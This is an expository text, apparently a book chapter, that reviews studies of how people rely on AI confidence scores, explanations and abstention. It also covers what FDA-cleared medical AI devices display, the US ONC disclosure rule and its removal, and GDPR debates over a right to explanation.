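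What people say about a model can differ from how they use it, so a survey about trust may not show how much they rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, participants said they were more confident in a simple model they could read than in a complicated one they couldn't, but their estimates followed both equally closely.

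When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves from their first guess towards the model's answer, divided by the distance between the two. If a participant first guesses $800,000, the model predicts $1.2 million and she settles on $1.1 million, the weight is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

### Confidence scores change what people do

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers used facts such as occupation and education to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, the worker made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Some workers saw how confident the model was. Workers earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

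The confidence scores affected reliance as intended. Workers who saw them switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see them switched at about the same rate at every confidence level.

However, the final decisions were no more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than the workers even when its confidence was low. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so workers who sensibly distrusted a low-confidence prediction had no better answer of their own.

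Other results are more favourable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues in which medical advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them.

Professionals can also combine a model's probability with their own judgement incorrectly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own information, just as MYCIN's combination rule treated overlapping evidence as independent.

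Suppose disease and health are equally likely at first, and the radiologist's reading and the model's prediction would each raise the odds of disease to 4 to 1 on its own. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if both reacted to the same shadow on the X-ray, the odds should stay close to 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who still combines them as if they were independent will overestimate the probability of disease, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

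### Learning to read a badly calibrated score

People can learn to correct for a consistently overconfident model. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual puzzle along with its confidence scores. Participants judged whether each answer was right and found out immediately. The puzzle had no visible solution, so they could judge only from the confidence score.

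One group saw an overconfident AI whose answers were more likely to be right than wrong only when it reported more than 75% confidence. These participants judged 55% of the answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten of 50. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The participant's general trust in the AI is b, and w is how strongly she responds to its stated confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60, so participants took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 65% chance that the AI was right. Each result then changed b and w by an amount that depended on how surprising the result was.

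For another group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of this group never learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

This is encouraging, but the participants got feedback within seconds, whereas a loan officer may get it years later or not at all. She is unlikely to learn the correction from experience, so the bank has to calibrate the model for her.

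### Explanations make advice more persuasive

Many early studies found that people made better decisions with a model's advice and explanations than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the model alone did better than people with its advice. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model alone 87%, and people advised by the model 75%. Anything that persuades people to follow such a model will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise the model's mistakes.

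Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who got the model's advice also saw its confidence, and some saw an explanation too. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases supporting the answer.

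On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the model's answer with a confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when an expert wrote them.

The average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the model was wrong. The third row of the underwriter's table shows the same pattern. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people reasons for a second answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

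*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations from a language model. Neutral and mildly persuasive explanations led people to follow the predictions more often, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy.

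In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 49.8% accurate after seeing an AI's answers and 48.8% accurate after also seeing explanations, even though their confidence had grown. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, and they would have done much better by following it. Explanations did not fix the larger problem here, which was that participants relied on the AI too little.

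### Doctors and a biased model

A doctor who could see how the pneumonia model made its predictions might have noticed its mistake about asthma. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians could catch this kind of mistake. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

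Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were coloured maps laid over the chest X-ray to mark the areas that most affected the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map for a biased model could highlight signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia.

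| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did about eleven points worse with the biased model than without AI, and explanations recovered about two of those points. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect of explanations could be a useful improvement, no change or a slight harm.

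This result weakens the argument that doctors will catch a faulty model if they can see its reasoning, but doesn't refute it for every kind of explanation. Doctors shown a patch of colour over a bone have to work out what the model was responding to, which they can read directly from a line such as "asthma: lower risk".

Maps of this kind may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and maps. The increase from adding maps was not statistically significant.

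### Readable models and unusual cases

Rudin proposed using models that people can read in full instead of relying on explanations. In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied whether participants could see the model's formula and whether the model used two facts or eight. The predictions were the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which made it the most interpretable version by the standards of a human-grounded test. But they were no better than others at following the model when doing so would have improved their estimates.

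The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price that was far too high. Participants who could see this in the formula corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. A repeat of the experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In another experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. This suggests that a bank could use the novelty filters described earlier to tell an underwriter when a file is unlike the training examples, which may help her more than showing her every weight in the model.

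### What people think a language model knows

With language models, the explanation is often part of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence.

The researchers tested how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by pairing one of each and checking which had the higher confidence. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only 59% to 60% for people's estimates and 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their text did not convey.

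Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure".

Steyvers and colleagues also looked at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were closer to the truth in these cases and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A person who can look up the answer could make better use of the warning.

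These models are now old, and newer ones may convey uncertainty differently. The study still shows why developers have to test people's impressions as well as the model's calibration.

### What people do when a system abstains

When a system passes a case to a person, it can show or hide the answer it was unsure about. Bhatt and Sargeant recommended hiding it, while Sargeant and colleagues later argued for showing it with a warning. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti.

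In one experiment, 198 people were asked whether 80 photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80, but the participants didn't know this. For each photograph, they saw one of four messages. The two figures marked "about" are inferred from the published averages.

| Message | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56.5% |
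| The model deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

People did best when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took this as a sign that the picture was difficult and looked more carefully. Showing the model's guess without a warning raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right but lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong.

The researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right half the time, so showing its guess lost about 1.8 points on average. If a right guess still gained 5.1 points and a wrong one still lost 8.7, showing the guess would help once the model was right on more than 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 63% of deferred cases. Showing the guess could therefore help or hurt at a bank that sends files to review when the model is between 60% and 80% confident. The 63% figure applies only to these photographs and people,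 but a deployer can measure its own.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found instead that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest along with the AI's predictions. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. Showing the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

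### Silence mistaken for a diagnosis

A system may also answer some questions about a case and abstain on others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied this with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. For example, the model might show its predictions for pneumonia and lung disease but display a message that it "defers to you" for heart failure. The clinicians then decided which conditions to treat.

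The table covers only the conditions for which the system withheld its prediction, or would have.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions, most of which were wrong, prevented the extra unneeded treatment. But clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The overall difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatment was statistically significant.

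Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm before starting that it didn't mean this. The predictions on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other two conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also more often doctors, older and male, so experience may not explain the difference.

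The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and about 11% of the hidden ones were correct. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses, so it would hide predictions less accurately.

Developers often estimate how well a person and a model will do together by combining the model's answers with the answers people gave, when working alone, to the cases it deferred. This estimate can be wrong because it assumes that people treat a deferred case like any other. In the wildlife study, people did better than this assumption predicts, while in the hospital study they missed more patients who needed treatment.

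### The person's skill relative to the model

The largest summary of this research, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found that the relative skill of the people and the AI mattered more than whether people saw confidence scores or explanations. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, a difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

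People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54.

One group of researchers in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, as the AI did on the hotel reviews, and keeping a person in charge of every decision will more often reduce accuracy.

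Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference overall across the experiments. They may still matter in some tasks, because the results varied enormously and an explanation that helps in one task and harms in another can show no average effect. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the analysis contains little evidence about systems that divide cases between the person and the AI.

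### Explanations that are cheap to check

An explanation can help people catch a mistake only if they are willing to make the effort to check it. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by having people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. They made little difference on easy mazes, where people could check the answer just as easily themselves. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

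Highlighting words in a beer review may have helped participants so little because they still had to read the review to know whether the highlights were misleading. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in a trivia question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. A reader can compare such an explanation directly with the question.

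An underwriter can easily check "missed payment in March" against the file. "Debts: −15 points" is harder to check, because she can confirm the debts but can't tell whether 15 points is reasonable.

### Deciding first

A system can also make people commit to an answer before it shows them its own. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design in 2021, along with two others in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These *cognitive forcing* designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately. People liked them less, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings.

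The apartment study had a similar result. In a later experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had, probably because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms.

However, people who commit to an answer may then defend it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in their first answer lowered the odds that people would adopt conflicting advice by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they had started one point more confident. Asking people to decide first therefore suits tasks where they follow the model too readily. Where they already ignore good advice, it could lead them to ignore more of it.

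### What short experiments leave out

The clinicians in the abstention study reviewed nine patients' cases on a screen in about 20 minutes and received a $50 gift card. They could not examine the patients, ask a colleague or see whether the treatment worked. In clinical practice, they would have more ways to find a model's mistakes and stronger reasons to look for them, but also less time and more interruptions.

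The AI in experiments also makes far more errors than most deployed systems should, because researchers need enough errors to study. In the confidence-learning study, it was wrong half the time. A radiologist may see hundreds of correct results before a wrong one, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. Short experiments could therefore underestimate overreliance, or overestimate it because participants haven't had time to learn where the model fails.

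A 20-minute test also cannot show whether people lose skills they stop using. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced the software and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the decline. If the loss of skill is real, it matters especially for abstention, because a system that defers its hardest cases depends on doctors who can still judge them alone.

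## What deployed systems show their operators

In a hospital, the software's manufacturer decides what appears on the screen, as researchers did for each participant in the experiments. The type of FDA clearance the software has limits what it can show.

### Flags, marks and scores

Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 deep-learning products that help doctors interpret medical images. The agency publishes a summary of each product's intended use and outputs. Two researchers independently reviewed every summary to find out what the products display, and checked online documentation for the few that were ambiguous. They sorted the products into five types.

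| Type of product | What the doctor gets |
|---|---|
| Triage | A flag on suspicious scans, so that she reads them sooner |
| Detection | Marks on the parts of the image that may show disease |
| Diagnosis | A score or category, without marks locating disease across the scan |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks, plus a score or category |
| Autonomous | A finished result, with no doctor reading the image |

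Triage tools made up 59% of the products and detection tools 19%. The autonomous type, to which IDx-DR belongs, had only one use.

The most common main output by far was binary, meaning that the software either flagged a scan or marked a spot, or did not. Numerical scores were much rarer, and categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" suspicion were about a third as common as scores. A binary output hides the model's confidence. If the software flags everything above 50%, a scan at 51% looks the same to the radiologist as one at 99%, so she can't tell which flag to treat more sceptically.

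Explanations were also scarce, and the most common category was no explanation. Most of the products that gave explanations showed a location, for example with a box or a heat map. Five described a finding in words, such as "round", five gave a measurement, such as its size, and one retrieved similar images from its training data. No product offered a counterfactual, which for a scan would be a slightly altered image that changes the model's answer.

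Even this count is generous to the manufacturers, because it includes as explanations the marks that detection software is designed to make. A box around part of a lung shows the radiologist where to look, but not why the model flagged that area. At most 11 of the 104 products offered anything beyond a location.

### What a triage tool may show

Many products lack explanations because of their type. A triage tool only changes the order in which radiologists read scans and doesn't mark the image. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage tools, while the 14 for breast cancer covered four of the five types. A radiologist checking for breast cancer may therefore get marks and a score, while one checking for a bleed gets only a flag. Even if the software could show where the bleed was, the manufacturer would need clearance for a different type of product to display it.

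Keeping the output minimal makes some sense, because a radiologist will read every scan anyway. But people may read too much into the flag. The FDA has sent health care providers a letter reminding them that triage software for blocked arteries in the brain does not diagnose a blockage and cannot rule one out. Clinicians could make the same mistake with an unflagged scan that they may have made when a model withheld its prediction.

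### Why a suspicion score may not be a probability

A manufacturer can show that its software is accurate even if patients who score 8 out of 10 don't have the 80% chance of disease that the score suggests. Accuracy is usually measured by sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. Both depend only on which side of the cut-off each patient falls. If the manufacturer squared every score, so that 0.8 became 0.64, and moved the cut-off to match, the software would flag the same patients. Sensitivity and specificity wouldn't change, but the two sets of scores couldn't both be calibrated, meaning that they couldn't both match the actual rates of disease.

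What a score means also depends on how common the disease is, as with a symptom. Suppose that 60% of examinations with cancer score 8 or more, compared with 3% of those without. In a test collection where half the women have cancer, about 95% of these high scores belong to women with the disease. In a screening programme where six women in 1,000 have it, about 11% do. A radiologist who learned what a high score means from the manufacturer's test results would badly overestimate the risk in screening.

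Doctors often can't find an AI device's test results in the FDA's summaries. Of the summaries for the 691 AI devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and July 2023, 24% report sensitivity and 22% report specificity. Only 4.5% report the demographics of the people studied, so a doctor usually can't tell from the summary whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like hers.

### How much has changed since 2023

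The counts of flags, marks and explanations stop in October 2023, and the market has grown quickly since. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counts 1,430 authorisations of AI devices up to December 2025. The FDA granted an average of 264 a year from 2023 to 2025, so more than half of the total came in those three years.

The newer devices also do different things. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, classified 1,016 authorisations. Software that measures features of an image was still the most common kind, but its share had recently declined, and more than 100 devices used AI to generate data. None used a large language model. The 2023 proportions are therefore a guide to how manufacturers designed image-reading software in its first years on the market and may not describe what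 a hospital would buy now.

### Explanations for engineers and managers

A company can regularly use software to explain its model without showing any explanations to the operator, such as a loan officer, or to the applicant. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Most of the explanation tools in use served the organisations' own engineers, who used them to find faults in the model.

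Managers are another audience for explanations. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people from five countries outside the United States. Most were public servants and contractors, and they worked on machine learning in areas such as policing, tax, prisons and child protection. Analysts at two tax agencies said they could have built neural networks but often chose logistic regression or random forests, partly because colleagues were more willing to accept a model that the analysts could explain. A random forest combines many decision trees, so people can't read it like a scorecard, but analysts can still show which variables matter most overall.

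A police contractor building a model of knife crime among gang members cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight. The contractor had agreed with the police beforehand on a target of about 75% accuracy, and argued that this avoided having to trade accuracy for transparency. Agreeing on a target doesn't show that the model was as accurate with eight variables as it would have been with 18,000.

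Operators may not see explanations even when a model is explainable. One tax analyst valued explanations for decisions that the agency had to justify to a taxpayer or a tribunal, but withheld them from the agency's auditors. The auditors learned what the model predicted, such as bankruptcy within six months, and which kinds of business it covered. They did not get the risk factors for each business, because the analyst feared that they would investigate according to those factors instead of the model's results.

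This worry deserves some weight because auditors' findings become the data for the next model. If auditors investigate only the factors shown on screen, the next model will learn mostly about those factors. However, Veale notes that most of the interviewees' concerns about gaming were hypothetical. Auditors who are not shown the reasons are also less able to notice when one is wrong.

The police projects used the same kind of output in quite different ways. One encouraged officers to use their own judgement to choose among the highest-risk locations. Another department's ethics committee told staff to work down the list in order, although professional judgement could still override the system. A ranked list doesn't show how much riskier the first person is than the tenth, so staff told to follow the order have little basis for departing from it.

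In a national crime-mapping project, local intelligence officers added what they knew to the maps, for instance that a building with many burglaries had just had its locks changed. A developer on the project told Veale that other precincts sometimes gave this job to someone less qualified. Patrols in different precincts could therefore receive very different advice even if the software's documentation was identical.

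These interviews took place in late 2016, and Veale did not choose the interviewees to be representative. The interviews are better evidence of why people show or hide explanations than of how often they do either.

### What builders of language-model systems have tried

The 13 people interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* all worked for one large technology company, and each had built a tool in which several language models work together and used it in their daily work. Their comments on transparency were mostly about what such tools should have. One wanted group chats or diagrams to let users follow how the models communicate, and another wanted a measure of bias in the generated text.

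Some doubted that users needed much of this yet. One builder thought it was too early to offer users transparency, and that developers should get it first so they could fix faults. The catch-22 in the title is that organisations need transparency before they can rely on a system for long, but at first they mainly want proof that it works. By the time they ask how it reaches its answers, they may already depend on it.

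During testing, one builder showed users the models' own confidence estimates in its tool's replies. The team considered letting users hide replies below a confidence level they chose. This filter could give false reassurance unless the team first corrected for the models' usual overconfidence.

A vendor can also give confidence information to developers without showing it to users. Since 2023, OpenAI has let programmers request the probabilities that some of its chat models assign to each word or part of a word. A company could build a confidence display from these probabilities, but they measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true. Neither example shows whether the major chatbots give users a confidence value.

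### What clinicians want from a prescribing system

It is easier to document what doctors want from AI systems than what those systems show them. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 US clinicians authorized to prescribe drugs, who were asked about AI agents that would issue prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. Utah is already testing a system that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs.

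About 67% of the clinicians would permit such prescribing only if the system stopped and passed a case to a person whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. On a five-point scale of safety compared with a system that never passes cases on, they rated a system with calibrated confidence 3.7 on average and one with uncalibrated confidence 2.1, so they thought a badly calibrated safeguard was worse than none. That may be too harsh, since poorly calibrated scores can still send the most doubtful cases to a doctor. But a doctor who trusts the safeguard may also check less.

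The clinicians also wanted different displays for different kinds of doubt.

| Preferred display | Several treatments are reasonable | The system has seen few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The clinicians recognised the distinction Hendrickx and colleagues drew between ambiguity and novelty, without knowing the technical terms. Their preference is sensible, because scores for competing options mean little when the model's training data included no similar cases. A product that shows only a flag can't satisfy this preference. Neither can one that shows only a single confidence score, because a low score could result from either ambiguity or novelty.

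Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and they answered questions about imaginary systems. The survey does not show what Utah's system displays, or whether clinicians would make better decisions with the screens they preferred. In the earlier experiments, people's preferences poorly predicted what helped them.

### The US rule on health-record software

LaRocco and colleagues distinguish general information about a model, which a hospital can read before using it, from information about a single decision. The United States briefly required general information for predictive tools in health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the standards for certifying health-record software. Certification matters commercially because hospitals and doctors need certified software for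 a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

From 1 January 2025, developers of certified software had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supplied with it, such as a tool that warns of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built and paid for a tool, whom it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

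Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to give access to plain-language descriptions to "a limited set of identified users", but not necessarily to everyone on a ward. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the developer could put the descriptions behind a link. For some attributes, including the results of tests on data from other sources and any studies of the tool's effect on patients, the developer could state that the information was not available. A tool could therefore comply with the rule without disclosing the facts that would best show whether it worked.

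Even an incomplete label could prompt a hospital to ask for missing evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had adopted, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A doctor can't work out these rates from a single alert, but a purchasing committee that saw no test results from outside hospitals on the label could ask for some.

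On 28 October 2026, ONC published a final rule that abolishes the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The change takes effect on 28 December, when the duty to disclose will have lasted just under two years. According to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, one reason was that developers reported that most clinical users engaged little with the information.

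Low readership among clinicians is evidence that the label often failed at the fourth stage of implementation, "received". But the developers who reported low readership also had to pay to produce the labels, and clinicians weren't the only intended readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the requirement, and that some named hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams as the real readers. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement unchanged. ONC's reason for the removal is a good argument against putting a long label on a busy doctor's screen, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to give hospitals the information.

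Developers may still provide the labels voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts, though a large hospital system is likely to have more bargaining power than a small rural clinic. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it is unclear whether that would include new disclosure duties.

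### Switched on, read and acted on

An FDA summary or a model label can show that a developer built a feature, but not whether a hospital switched it on, whether doctors looked at it or whether they changed a decision because of it. To find out whether doctors changed their decisions, a hospital would need records of what they decided before and after seeing the output.

In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, which draws on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved at least 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not, which is strong evidence that they did more than repeat its answer. These figures don't show whether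 a score or an explanation helped them.

Researchers seldom examine whether a system makes people better off. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A registered clinical trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
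| Tested on patient outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to existing devices, which usually does not require an outcome trial.

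The search may have missed some studies. It found trial registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it could overlook a trial that a hospital or foreign university had organised itself. The automated search for publications could also miss papers that don't use the product's commercial name. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes as the search found, that would be only about 2% of the devices.

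An outcome trial may not show whether a confidence score or an explanation helps, because any benefit could come from the device's predictions alone. To measure what the display adds, researchers would have to compare predictions with and without it, as Jabbour and colleagues did with written cases, but track outcomes in real patients.

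## The right to explanation in European law

A refused loan applicant may see only the refusal, while the system's operator sees its output. What else the applicant can find out depends largely on the law. In the EU, her rights come mainly from the GDPR, which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. In 2016, the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed that it would let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Government bodies and journalists made similar claims.

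In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the law contained no such right. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on what EU law means, ruled that it did. The ruling contradicted only part of the paper's argument, and several of the gaps the paper identified remain.

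### What counts as an explanation

Wachter and colleagues draw two distinctions. An explanation can describe how a system works in general or why it reached one decision, and a company can give it before or after the decision. For a loan, the possibilities look like this:

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | The bank tells applicants that it scores them on income, debts and past payments, and that a low score can mean a refusal | The bank can give the same description |
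| Why it reached this decision | Normally impossible, because there is no decision yet | The bank tells the applicant her score, which facts it used and how much each one counted |

The "impossible" cell has an exception. If the bank publishes a simple scorecard in full, an applicant can work out her own result before she applies.

When people spoke of a right to explanation, they usually meant a right to have a specific decision explained after it was made. Wachter and colleagues deny that the GDPR grants this right, but they accept that it entitles people to a general description of the system. They call this entitlement a "right to be informed".

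### Articles 13 to 15, Article 22 and Recital 71

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

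Recital 71 of the GDPR lists almost the same safeguards as Article 22, but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law and set out its reasons. The CJEU held in 1989 that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule.

The drafting history suggests that lawmakers left the right to explanation out of Article 22 on purpose. The European Parliament's 2013 draft put it in the binding article. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted it in a recital, and the final text did so. Wachter and colleagues add that it would be unfair to fine a company for breaching a duty the law had never clearly stated.

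Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people how it uses their data. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, the notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person. A company that collects data directly from the person must give this notice when it collects the data, and one that gets the data elsewhere generally has up to a month. Since the notice normally comes before any decision, it can only describe how the system works in general.

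Article 15 was harder for them to dismiss. It entitles people to the same information in the same words, but on request and with no deadline, so an applicant can ask after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues concede that the wording alone does not settle whether she is then entitled to the reasons for it. They give three arguments that she is not:

- "Envisaged consequences" looks to the future, and the German version refers to the effects that the company intends. Neither phrase makes much sense for a decision already taken.
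- Articles 13 and 14 use identical words for a general description, so Article 15 probably means the same thing.
- The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, had a similar right of access, and most countries had read it narrowly.

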